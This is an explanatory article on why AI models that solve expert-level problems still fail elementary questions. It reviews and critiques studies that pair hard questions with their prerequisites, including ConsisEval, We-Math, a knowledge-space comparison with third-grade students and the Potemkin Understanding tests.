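# Expert-Level Answers and Unreliable Basic Knowledge in AI Models

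## What expert answers presuppose, and how basic knowledge can fail

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now solve problems that take experts days but still get some elementary questions wrong. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026. According to its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave the same model 544 questions that people usually solve in about a minute. It answered 97% correctly on a single try. Its success rate fell to 83% when it had to answer four close versions of a question correctly, four times each, and it did worst on questions about images. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 92%, the best result of the 18 models in the main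 comparison.

One question includes a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but several models from different companies got it wrong (Kelly and colleagues do not name the models). Whether this is worrying depends on what the expert answers rely on. A mathematician who miscounts mugs can still prove theorems, but an engineer who confuses metres and feet should not design bridges, because the designs depend on correct measurements.

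A language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) explains that it predicts the next word badly at first and improves as it trains on more sentences. Strictly, it predicts the next token, which may be a word, part of a word or some other symbol. It gives every possible token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Commercial models usually pick with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

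A reasoning model is a language model with extra training in working through a problem before answering. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes "chain of thought" as a term of art for the stream of text that comes before the answer. Despite the name, this text may not be a record of how the model reached its answer.

A benchmark is a collection of questions for measuring what models can do, and the choice of questions affects what a score means. To build *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected any question that leading models of the time could already answer. Kelly and colleagues looked for easy questions and kept only those that at least one model had failed. Neither collection is a fair sample of what people usually ask models.

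The usual word for this unevenness is "jagged", which comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). The paper reports an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom worked with GPT-4, then the most capable model available. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the work and were 25% faster than those without it. On another task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, 84% of the consultants working alone found the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also got an overview of how to prompt it. The "jagged technological frontier" is the boundary between what the model can and cannot help with, and it is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on either side.

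The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024. His example was a model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consulting experiment, replied within three minutes to point out the earlier term, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. The word "jagged" has since become standard. The second International AI Safety Report used it to describe leading systems, in a passage quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has "the jagged frontier" in its subtitle and applies the phrase to the company's own coding agents.

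Both phrases describe a surprising pattern of successes and failures. Neither implies that the hard task depends on the easy one, but anyone deciding whether to trust an expert answer needs to know whether it does.

### Three senses of "basic"

Suppose a doctor orders a drug at 5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute for an 80-kilogram patient. The bag contains 1.6 milligrams of the drug per millilitre. How fast should the pump run?

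The patient needs 5 × 80 = 400 micrograms a minute, or 24,000 micrograms an hour. A milligram is 1,000 micrograms, so this is 24 milligrams an hour, and 24 ÷ 1.6 gives 15 millilitres an hour. Anyone who forgets to convert micrograms to milligrams gets 15,000 millilitres an hour.

Knowing that a milligram is 1,000 micrograms is basic in three senses. People find it easier than calculating the pump rate, schools teach it earlier, and the calculation requires it. Other knowledge is basic in only some of these senses. Nursing students also learn early to convert pounds to kilograms, but this calculation does not use that skill because the patient's chart already gives kilograms. A small child could count the vials on the bedside tray, but the pump rate does not depend on that count.

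Counting the coffee mugs, like counting the vials, is basic only in the sense that people find it easy, because proofs and dose calculations don't require spotting steam in a picture. If a model miscounts such objects, a hospital has good reason not to let it take stock from photographs, but much less reason to doubt its arithmetic.

How easy a question is for people is a poor guide to how easy it is for models. Kelly and colleagues found that the categories of question people answered more accurately tended to be the ones models answered less accurately. Across 19 categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Their method of choosing questions that models get wrong may have exaggerated this pattern, but it is unlikely to have produced all of it.

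It is harder to tell whether an expert answer presupposes a skill that schools teach earlier, because that can depend on the method used to reach the answer. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) gives the example of a model that solves a complex differential equation but also ranks 2.11 above 2.9. Children learn to compare decimals years before they learn about differential equations, but solving the equation quite possibly doesn't require comparing them if the solution is a formula. If a model finds the solution numerically, by improving an estimate until the error drops below some threshold, it has to compare decimals at every step.

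A person or model can also answer a question correctly without the knowledge it was meant to test. A nurse with a printed table of pump rates can read off 15 millilitres an hour without converting anything. If a multiple-choice question offers 0.015, 15 and 15,000 millilitres an hour, a test-taker can choose 15 because it is the only option that looks plausible for a pump. When such shortcuts are available, a correct answer is weaker evidence that whoever gave it could do the underlying steps.

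A prerequisite is knowledge or skill that a harder task requires. "Requires" can mean that the answer logically depends on it, that people learn it earlier, or only that people find it easier. A basic-knowledge failure occurs when a model gets a prerequisite wrong but succeeds on the harder tasks that require it. The failure is most serious when the dependence is logical, because then the model either reached the expert answer by a shortcut or has the knowledge but does not use it reliably.

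### Four ways to get it wrong

Suppose a model sets the pump to fifteen litres an hour. The simplest explanation is that it doesn't know how many micrograms are in a milligram and would give a wrong number every time it was asked. That would be surprising in a current model, because the fact is so common. Such a gap is easier to imagine with an obscure unit or one hospital's local rule, and giving the model a reference to consult ought to help.

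A more awkward case is a model that answers "1,000" when asked directly but leaves the factor out halfway through a dose calculation. It holds the fact but does not use it in context. Kelly and colleagues saw something similar with well-known riddles. When they changed a key condition, models sometimes gave the textbook answer to the original riddle, even though the new condition was in the question. A quiz on isolated facts cannot detect this failure because the model would pass, so the test has to put the fact inside a task that uses it.

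A model may also convert correctly on most attempts but not all, which a single trial can easily miss. If a model gets each dose right nine times in ten, and its errors are independent, it has a 90% chance of passing a one-question test but only about a 12% chance of getting twenty doses right in a row. Kelly and colleagues found that roughly half of the shortfall in reliability came from this sort of inconsistency, and the other half from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt. Asking several times and taking the most common answer helps with occasional errors, but not with a mistake the model makes every time.

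Finally, a model may misread its input. In a photograph of the doctor's order, a handwritten "µg" can look like "mg", and a model that misreads it may then do everything else correctly with the wrong unit. This is not really a failure of knowledge, although the result can be just as bad for the patient. Misreading probably also explains the miscounted mugs. Kelly and colleagues had another AI model sort the wrong answers by cause, and it classified 73% as errors of visual perception. That figure is approximate because no human checked most of the labels, but a second AI judge arrived at nearly the same share.

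A single wrong answer rarely reveals which of these has happened. To find out, a tester can ask for the fact on its own, repeat the full question several times, and type out anything that was in an image. If the error disappears when the order is typed, the model misread the photograph. If the error still appears on every run, but the model answers the direct question correctly, then it has the fact and is not applying it.

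Basic-knowledge failures differ from hallucinations, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe as "incorrect but plausible results". A model that invents a journal article about the drug has hallucinated, but the pump rate doesn't depend on that article. An error of any form is a basic-knowledge failure if the model correctly answers harder questions that depend on the same knowledge. The two can overlap, since a model that lacks the conversion factor may well make one up and state it with complete confidence.

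### Why exams work for people

An exam covers a small part of what a candidate ought to know, and the examiners infer the rest. Nobody asks a newly qualified pharmacist how many micrograms there are in a milligram, for example, because people who pass an advanced exam nearly always know the basics. People mostly learn things in order, and each stage makes them practise the one before, so a student who cannot convert units will probably run into trouble long before the final exam. Human memory is also limited, so very few people could pass an advanced exam by memorising answers to questions they do not understand.

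Psychologists have built on this regularity. Knowledge space theory maps which questions presuppose which others, and some tests rely on keystone questions, which people tend to get right only if they have grasped the concept behind them. People still make mistakes. The human volunteers in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly answered about 91% of the questions they tried that made the final selection. But examiners have long experience of which human errors tend to occur together.

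There is much less evidence to rely on with models. The researcher Olawale Salaudeen, who helped organise the workshop that Stanford HAI describes, thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the traits that explain a model's behaviour are very different from human ones. If so, passing an advanced exam may not imply the same things about a model as it does about a person.

Bhatia built a small example of how the implication can fail. He trained a tiny language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Each solution started from a randomly scrambled board. The model solved 99.9% of new scrambled boards, and it cannot have memorised them, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. But it failed on a board one move away from being solved, and on one that was already solved. It gave its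 mistaken opening moves a probability of over 97%.

The model failed because its training data contained practically no puzzles that started out easy. Random boards are almost always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. Every successful solution passes through a board that is one move from done, so the model had made that last move correctly at the end of thousands of long solutions. But it could not make the same move when the puzzle began there. In the dose example, this would correspond to a model that has learned the conversion factor but leaves it out.

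This toy example shows that a system can solve hard cases without being able to solve easy ones. It doesn't show how often large models fail in the same way. They learn from enormous amounts of text, including plenty of schoolbook arithmetic, so their gaps should appear elsewhere.

Finding such gaps in commercial models requires asking the same model both the hard question and its prerequisite, which popular examples often fail to do. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy has since argued that many people judge AI by the silly mistakes of free or outdated versions, while others use the latest models for serious work. The comparison also goes out of date quickly. When the mathematician Timothy Gowers reviewed that summer's results, which included a solution to a central problem in group theory, he joked that the "distant future" in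 which someone might read his post was a month away (Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*). Old and free models don't explain every contrast, since GPT-6 Astra produced both halves of the one at the start of this section. But that contrast doesn't test a prerequisite either, because nothing in the research mathematics depended on the pictures.

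## Tests that pair hard questions with their prerequisites

Before testers can pair a hard question with its prerequisites, they have to decide what the prerequisites are. Researchers in student assessment worked on this problem in the 1980s, and others have since applied their theory to AI models.

### Knowledge space theory

Doignon and Falmagne (1985) treated a field of knowledge as a large set of questions, and defined a person's knowledge state as the subset that person can solve. An exam mark is much less detailed, because two students with the same mark may have solved quite different questions.

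Some subsets make no sense as knowledge states. The pump example includes the skills of converting units, dividing decimals and calculating the pump rate, which form eight possible subsets. If calculating the rate requires both of the other skills, nobody can have that skill without them, which rules out three subsets. The remaining five are no skills, conversion alone, division alone, both of these, and all three. Each is "closed" under the prerequisite order, meaning that if it contains a skill, it also contains everything that skill requires.

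With more topics, prerequisites rule out a much larger share of the subsets. Doignon and Falmagne (2015) give an example in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* with ten algebra topics, from adding integers to solving word problems with systems of equations. The ten topics form 1,024 subsets, but only 34 are knowledge states. Ruling out so many subsets is why assessment can be quick. A full course in beginning algebra may have 650 topics and many millions of states, yet 25 to 35 well-chosen questions are enough to assess a student. Millions of students have used ALEKS, a teaching system that works this way.

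The original theory is a little more flexible than a fixed list of prerequisites. Its main assumption is that combining two knowledge states always gives another, so if one student knows some topics and a second student knows others, a third could know all of them. Closed lists of prerequisites satisfy this assumption, but so do subjects with several routes to the same skill. The printed table of pump rates is one such route, so if the test allows it, "table and pump rate" is a possible knowledge state and unit conversion is no longer strictly required. A test with a fixed list that includes unit conversion would count a nurse who relies on the table as incoherent.

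### Two tests from 2024

The simplest paired test pairs each hard question with one easy question. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents ConsisEval, a set of 732 such pairs. The easy questions come from existing tests of school mathematics, programming and following instructions. GPT-4 drafted harder versions of each one, and human annotators chose the best draft and corrected it. In one pair, the easy question is how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder question is how many windows there are if every bedroom has two.

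The annotators checked that the steps or knowledge needed for the easy question were always a proper subset of those needed for the hard one. The dependence is therefore logical, at least if the model solves the problem in the intended way. Yang and colleagues estimated the chance of a correct answer to each question by asking it repeatedly, and then calculated a consistency score:

consistency score = Σ P(easy) × P(hard) / Σ P(hard)

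The score, computed over all the pairs, is the probability that a model gets the easy question right, given that it got the hard one right. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, 92.2%, and Baichuan2-7B, a much smaller model, had the lowest, 51.0%. Some of GPT-4's failures came from misreading the question or getting distracted by irrelevant information.

Even so, these failures don't show that GPT-4 Turbo lacked elementary mathematics. It scored 96.2% on the easy mathematics questions overall and 96.8% on those whose harder version it had solved. Occasional slips would produce this pattern of high scores with little difference between them. Yang and colleagues put the theoretical human score at 100%, but only by ignoring carelessness.

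*We-Math* (Qiao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tests models on harder problems and on all of their parts. Its main evaluation uses 525 composite problems with pictures, covering topics such as shapes, measurement and position. Experts divided each one into two or three one-step problems, with the answer to each step supplied as a condition for the next. Failing the composite problem and at least one part counts as "insufficient knowledge", failing only the composite problem counts as "inadequate generalization", and getting everything right counts as "complete mastery". Qiao and colleagues call the fourth outcome, solving the composite problem but failing a part, "rote memorization". It is also a failure of basic knowledge, because the composite problem logically requires the part that the model got wrong.

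GPT-4o, the best model Qiao and colleagues tested, solved 281 of the composite problems but failed at least one part of 96 of them, or 34%. Because models can be unstable, the researchers also used a looser rule. For a two-step problem, it counts a correct answer as rote memorization only if the model fails both parts. That left 3 cases, or about 1%.

"Rote memorization" is a strong name for the other 93 cases. GPT-4o answered 73% of the one-step problems correctly. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have failed at least one part of 47% of two-step problems and 61% of three-step problems, whether or not it solved the whole. Among the problems it did solve, it failed at least one part of only 34%, so it did better on those parts than random errors would predict. Weaker models had a more serious problem. G-LLaVA-13B, a geometry model, had a rate of 36% even under the looser rule.

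Both tests are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are more than two years old. No one seems to have published a repeat of ConsisEval on 2026 models, and Kelly and colleagues didn't pair their elementary tasks with harder ones.

### Comparing models with 18,066 students

*Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026) compared models with real students on a much larger network of questions. The student records come from *XES3G5M*, for which Liu, Liu and colleagues collected 5.5 million answers from 18,066 third-grade students in China, in class and from homework. Seo, Ryu and colleagues had already translated the questions into English in *Behavior-Aware Item Modeling via Dynamic Procedural Solution Representations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026). Cui and colleagues removed duplicates and questions with images,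 leaving 4,118.

They took their prerequisite order from New York State's mathematics standards, which divide school mathematics into 480 concepts and record which ones build on which. GPT-4.1-mini then labelled each question with the concepts it involves, usually just one. One question counts as a prerequisite of another if every concept in the first is a prerequisite of some concept in the second. On average, a question had 16.4 prerequisites. (A partial order, the kind of relation Cui and colleagues use, relates every concept to itself. Read literally, their rule therefore makes two questions on the same concept prerequisites of each other, and they don't say whether they excluded such pairs.)

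Most of these prerequisites are things schools teach earlier, but it is less clear that the harder question logically needs them. Cui and colleagues argue that the order should apply to any reliable reasoner because it belongs to mathematics itself. For example, they think a model that fails at 3 + 3 but gets 3 × 3 right is unlikely to have reasoned its way to the correct answer. But children who have memorized their times tables don't work out 3 × 3 by adding either.

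Matching questions by concept can also pair a question with a prerequisite it doesn't need. One question in the data asks how many trees fit along a 24-metre road, with a tree every 4 metres and none at either end. The answer is five, one fewer than the number of gaps. GPT-4.1-mini labelled this question as measuring length by laying shorter objects end to end. It could therefore become a prerequisite of any question whose concept builds on measuring length, although most such questions don't involve counting gaps between trees.

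For each question q that a learner answers correctly, Cui and colleagues calculate a prerequisite satisfaction ratio (PSR):

PSR(q) = |Pre(q) ∩ K| / |Pre(q)|

Here Pre(q) is the set of q's prerequisite questions, K is the set of all questions the learner answered correctly, and the vertical bars mean the number of questions in a set. If a learner solves a question with 16 prerequisites and gets 12 of them right, the ratio is 0.75. Cui and colleagues average the ratios in two ways, with all sums running over the questions in K:

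macro PSR = Σ PSR(q) / |K|

micro PSR = Σ |Pre(q) ∩ K| / Σ |Pre(q)|

The macro average gives every correctly answered question the same weight, while the micro average gives more weight to questions with many prerequisites. Another reported measure is how often the ratio is exactly 1, meaning the learner got every prerequisite right.

| Learner | Accuracy | Micro PSR | Macro PSR | All prerequisites met | All met, verified subset |
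|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.7% | 0.299 | 0.353 | 8.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 0.638 | 0.618 | 12.7% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.6% | 0.790 | 0.748 | 20.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.1% | 0.828 | 0.820 | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 0.849 | 0.846 | 31.1% | 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.9% | 0.862 | 0.817 | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 0.862 | 0.832 | 28.0% | 21.5% |
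| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.5% | 0.939 | 0.925 | 48.2% | 55.7% |
| Students | 79.6% | 0.936 | 0.942 | 72.7% | 81.6% |

The best of the eight models, Qwen3-Next-80B, met all the prerequisites for 48.16% of its correct answers. The students did so for 72.7% of theirs, although four of the models had higher accuracy. None of the eight is comparable to GPT-6 Astra, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

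Labelling errors don't seem to explain the gap. Cui and colleagues checked 400 questions by hand and found that GPT-4.1-mini had labelled 317 correctly. When they repeated the analysis on this verified subset, the best model's score rose to 55.7% and the students' to 81.6%. Both scores probably rose because questions in this subset have only 7.69 prerequisites on average, which leaves fewer chances to miss one.

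Grading the models' written reasoning would not have revealed the same differences, because a score for one piece of reasoning cannot show whether a model would get other questions right. GPT-4.1-mini scored the reasoning of five of the models for relevance, coherence and accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B all scored between 4.76 and 4.93 for relevance, but they met all the prerequisites for 21%, 27% and 25% of their correct answers, respectively.

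### Showing models the prerequisites

If a model builds its answers on prerequisites, a reminder of them might help. Cui and colleagues gave models three worked examples before the question and measured the change in accuracy, which they call scaffolding gain:

scaffolding gain = (|K with examples| − |K without examples|) / |Q|

Q is the full set of 1,417 test questions. The examples were prerequisites of the question, questions on the same skill, questions with similar wording or meaning, or questions chosen at random.

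Prerequisite examples had little effect. They raised accuracy by 0.70 percentage points for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.50 for Qwen3-Next-80B, and lowered it by 0.56 for Qwen2.5-7B. These are changes of about ten, seven and eight answers out of 1,417, which random variation could easily explain. Examples on the same skill or with similar content gave the largest gains, and random examples worked as well as prerequisites for Qwen2.5-32B.

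Cui and colleagues conclude that models benefit from matching patterns in the examples more than from activating prerequisite knowledge. That may be right, but a model that already knows the prerequisites would also gain little from seeing them again. A competent nurse doesn't get better at pump rates by reading three solved unit conversions first. Qiao and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they gave models short descriptions of the relevant concepts, which substantially reduced "insufficient knowledge" but did little for "inadequate generalization". The difference makes sense if information mainly helps models that lack it. (Prompts that lead a model through a problem one part at a time are a separate kind of experiment.)

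Le and Abel (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?*, asked 13 models to list the prerequisites of 3,196 occupational skills, and the best models' lists closely matched those of experts. But a model could name a skill's prerequisites correctly and still be unable to use them.

### Do models know the same things?

Perhaps models have a coherent order of their own that differs from the human one. Cui and colleagues reasoned that a stronger model should then know nearly everything a weaker one knows. For two learners with sets of correct answers K₁ and K₂, they calculated:

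overlap = |K₁ ∩ K₂| / min(|K₁|, |K₂|)

This is the share of the weaker learner's correct answers that the stronger learner also got right. Some overlap is inevitable, because a model with 85% accuracy will get about 85% of any random set of questions right. If p is the stronger learner's accuracy, a corrected version removes this effect:

normalised overlap = (overlap − p) / (1 − p)

An overlap score of 0 is what chance would produce, and 1 means that the stronger learner got everything right that the weaker one did. The score was nearly 1 between groups of students, lower among the open models, and only 0.38 between GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cui and colleagues suggest that the open models resemble each other because they share training data.

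A score of 0.38 is less bad than it sounds, because without the correction, GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered about 91% of the questions Claude got right. The comparison with students is also uneven. Cui and colleagues divided the students into low, middle and high groups, leaving out the top tenth, and counted a question as known to a group if the group's average accuracy on it was above 50%. Averaging over thousands of students removes most individual slips, but the models' slips remained in the data.

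### How much would random errors explain?

A model that knew all of this mathematics but slipped at random on 7.5% of questions would have the same accuracy as Qwen3-Next-80B. Because its slips would be unrelated to which questions depend on which, its chance of getting all n prerequisites right would be 0.925 to the power n. That is about 28% for 16.4 prerequisites and about 55% for 7.69.

On the verified subset, random slips predict 55% and the model scored 55.7%. On the full set it scored 48.16%, well above the predicted 28%, but that prediction is too low because it treats every question as if it had the average number of prerequisites. If half the questions had one prerequisite and half had 32, for an average of 16.5, the model would meet all the prerequisites for 92.5% of the first half and about 8% of the second, or 50% overall. Questions with few prerequisites raise the result by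 more than questions with many lower it, so any spread around the average pushes the true baseline above 28%. It is impossible to say how far without the full distribution, but the observed 48.16% could well be no higher than random slips would produce.

The other strong models also score near or below this baseline. On the verified subset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 28.1%, where random slips would give about 26%, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 21.5%, where they would give about 28%. One missed elementary question can count against dozens of harder ones, so a few chance errors may change these figures a lot.

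None of this rules out real gaps, since a model with gaps scattered across the curriculum would get similar results. Repeating the questions would help to separate slips from gaps. Later versions of knowledge space theory make this distinction by including probabilities for lucky guesses and careless errors, as Cui and colleagues note, but the prerequisite satisfaction ratio counts every wrong answer as missing knowledge.

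### How were the students counted?

For the students, with 79.6% accuracy and 16.4 prerequisites, the same calculation gives all prerequisites met for only about 2% of correct answers if slips are random. The reported figure is much higher, at 72.7%, but the students didn't take the same test as the models. On average, each student answered about 307 of the 7,652 questions in the original dataset, or 4%, so they had never tried most of the prerequisites.

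Cui and colleagues don't say how they counted prerequisites that a student never attempted. They almost certainly didn't count them as failures, since students who had tried so few questions could hardly have met 94% of their prerequisites. They may have excluded them, in which case many of the students' correct answers would have had only one or two prerequisites to check. If slips were random at 79.6% accuracy, one prerequisite would be met 80% of the time and two would both be met 63% of the time, so 72.7% would be unremarkable.

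A student who had tried only one prerequisite and got it wrong would have a ratio of 0. This should happen fairly often, but fewer than 0.01% of the students' ratios were below 0.2. Such a low share would make more sense if Cui and colleagues had pooled all the students into one "human learner" and counted a question as known when most students got it right. They describe such pooling only for the overlap test, so it is unclear whether they also did so here.

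Pooling would raise the human figure considerably. Suppose every student has an 80% chance of getting each of 16 prerequisites right. A single student gets all 16 right about 3% of the time. But for each prerequisite, most students answer correctly, so the pooled learner knows all 16. The 79.6% accuracy in the table would then be misleading too, because it describes a typical student, while the pooled learner might answer well over 90% of the questions correctly.

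Mixing students of different ability has a much smaller effect if each student's answers are recorded separately. It still raises the expected ratio, because stronger students give more of the correct answers and also know more of the prerequisites. But with three equally large groups at 64%, 80% and 89% accuracy, as in the overlap test, the ratio rises only from about 0.78 to 0.79. Differences in ability therefore can't explain a ratio of 0.94, but pooling the answers might.

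A fairer comparison would give each model the same questions that one student answered. Alternatively, researchers could ask each model the same questions many times and count a question as known when most of the model's answers to it are correct, as they would for a pooled group of students.

### Why did a strong model score only 84%?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 16% of these questions wrong, although they were given to third graders. Some of the questions are real puzzles, and problems with the test may also have contributed to the errors.

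Translation can damage questions like these. When *Automated Knowledge Concept Annotation and Question Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2024) put the same dataset through Google Translate, fill-in questions lost their blanks and became statements such as "There are different ways to wear it." Cui and colleagues used a different translation, made by Seo and colleagues with GPT-5-nano, and the sample questions they print still have their blanks. Seo and colleagues inspected 1,000 solutions a model wrote for the translated questions and found faults in only 1.3%. But that model had seen the reference solutions, so it could have reached the right answer even where the question was unclear.

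Grading is another possible source of error. The answer to one question, about when two cars will meet, is 13:00. A model might reasonably write "13", "1 p.m." or "five hours after the first car leaves". Cui and colleagues told the models to put the final answer in a box but don't describe how they matched it with the reference answer. A strict match would penalise some models more than others.

The overlap scores give a rough idea of how much of this could be due to flaws in the test. The score of 0.38 implies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini failed the same questions about 7% of the time. If their errors were independent, that figure would be about 2%. The questions both models failed may be hard, or may have a faulty translation or answer key. Qwen3-Next-80B failed 7.5% of the questions in total, so if it was graded the same way, faulty questions probably can't explain all of Claude's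 errors. Differences in answer format might explain some of the rest.

Even a few faulty questions would greatly lower scores on the strictest measure. By the same rough calculation as before, if 7% of the questions had no recoverable answer in English, a perfect mathematician would answer all 16.4 prerequisites correctly only about 30% of the time. Any gate that required a model to pass every prerequisite would have the same weakness. The students answered the questions in the original Chinese, so translation errors could lower only the models' scores. Running the models on the Chinese originals would show how much these errors mattered.

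## Tests that compare defining a concept with using it

One way to test whether a model can use what it knows is to ask it to explain a concept and then give it tasks that use the same concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) did this with 32 concepts. The models nearly always defined them correctly but often misused them.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the missing last word of a poem's third line. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the word had to rhyme with "out", but GPT-4o chose "soft", perhaps because it sounds a little like "frost" and "lost". When asked separately whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it seemed to recognise that they don't. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin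 understanding", after Potemkin villages, which are façades with no houses behind them.

### Keystone sets

The theory behind the test starts from how people misunderstand concepts. An "interpretation" of a concept is a rule that labels each relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0). It is written as a function f: X → {0, 1}, where X is the set of relevant texts. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains all the interpretations that people might hold, including mistaken ones.

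Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways. A haiku has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, but some people think the middle line has 8, and others think any three-line poem counts. An examiner shows a student a haiku and a poem with three six-syllable lines. A student who expects 8 syllables in the middle line will reject the haiku, and a student who thinks any three-line poem counts will accept the other poem. Only a student who knows the correct rule will judge both correctly.

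These two poems form a keystone set. Formally, a keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which the following holds:

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

"Minimal" means that removing any one of the texts breaks the guarantee. In the haiku example, either poem alone would fail to rule out one of the misunderstandings.

The guarantee covers only human interpretations. A model might judge both poems correctly but reject any haiku printed without punctuation, a mistake that people don't make. It would pass the exam without having the concept, and every haiku it wrongly rejected would be a "potemkin". If F_l is the set of interpretations that models might hold, an exam built for people is valid for models when F_l equals F_h or lies inside it, because models don't need to make every human mistake. A model's exam score still predicts how it will do on similar questions,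 but doesn't guarantee that it can use the concept elsewhere.

The theory does not account for careless mistakes. It treats an interpretation as fixed, so one miscounted syllable makes f differ from f\*, even for a person who understands haiku. The prerequisite satisfaction ratio of Cui and colleagues has the same weakness.

### Four tasks for each concept

The 32 concepts are 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define each one, graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 211 (94.2%). They treated a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what a haiku is.

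The researchers counted a model's results on three other tasks only if it had defined the concept correctly. In the classification task, they asked the model whether an example was a true instance of the concept. They wrote some of the literary examples and took others from recent poetry competitions, while economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. The examples of biases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

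In the generation task, each model had to produce one example of each concept that met extra conditions. For a literary concept, the example might have to be about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity". In the editing task, the model had to change an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing section of a haiku.

The potemkin rate measures how often a model fails at such a task after defining the concept correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classifying rate is 0.44 in the published paper's main table, which seems to be a misprint, since the seven models' rates average 0.55 and the detailed table in the appendix also gives 0.55.

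The generating rate varied widely by subject, averaging about 0.71 in game theory, 0.40 for literary techniques and 0.16 for psychological biases across the seven models. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all nine game theory tasks. These tasks involved more than understanding the concept. For example, constructing a game whose equilibrium has one player choosing an action with a specified probability also takes arithmetic, which a model could get wrong even if it understood equilibria.

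At least one condition was impossible to meet if read literally. Some prompts for a symmetric game, which looks the same to both players, could require every number in the payoff table to be different, counting both players' payoffs. But in a symmetric game, both players can get the same payoffs, so every number appears at least twice. This could have affected at most seven of the 224 responses, so it doesn't explain the overall result.

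### Models that grade themselves

A model that misuses a concept may have a wrong but stable idea of it, or it may contradict itself. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed the model each example and asked whether it was a true instance. They tested the same seven models and two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o1-mini and o3-mini. The average "incoherence" score was 0.22.

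They also built an automatic test that doesn't need a list of concepts. A model first answers a question from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. If it gets the question right, it writes five new questions about the same concept, answers them and grades its own answers. In the paper's example, Claude correctly answers a question about second cousins. It then asks how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answers "third cousins" but marks that answer wrong.

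When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong. The test misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it, so Mancoridis and colleagues call the result, 0.62, a lower bound on the potemkin rate. To catch models that approve everything, they also had each model introduce a subtle error into its answer and grade the altered version.

The bound covers mistakes anywhere in this process, so it is less alarming than a bound on wrong answers alone. If a model got 15% of its answers wrong and independently misgraded 15% of them, it would reject its own answers about 26% of the time. The grading prompt also required everything in an answer, including the reasoning, to be completely correct, so a right answer with a careless explanation could count as a potemkin.

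### Which scores were doubled?

A score of 0.55 for classifying doesn't mean that models got 55% of the examples wrong. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions will be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1:

potemkin rate for classifying = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

The plain error rate is therefore 27.5%. Doubling it is a reasonable way to show how close a model is to guessing, but readers can easily mistake the result for the share of wrong answers.

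Only the classification rate is doubled, so halving all three rates would also be a mistake. The paper describes the doubling only for tasks with a chance level of one half, and its captions mention it only for the classification scores. GPT-4o's rate for generating game theory examples was 0.78, or seven failures out of nine. Doubling would give an even number of ninths, so this rate cannot have been doubled. Neither can Gemini 2.0's rate of 0.09 for editing in psychology, which is one failure out of eleven.

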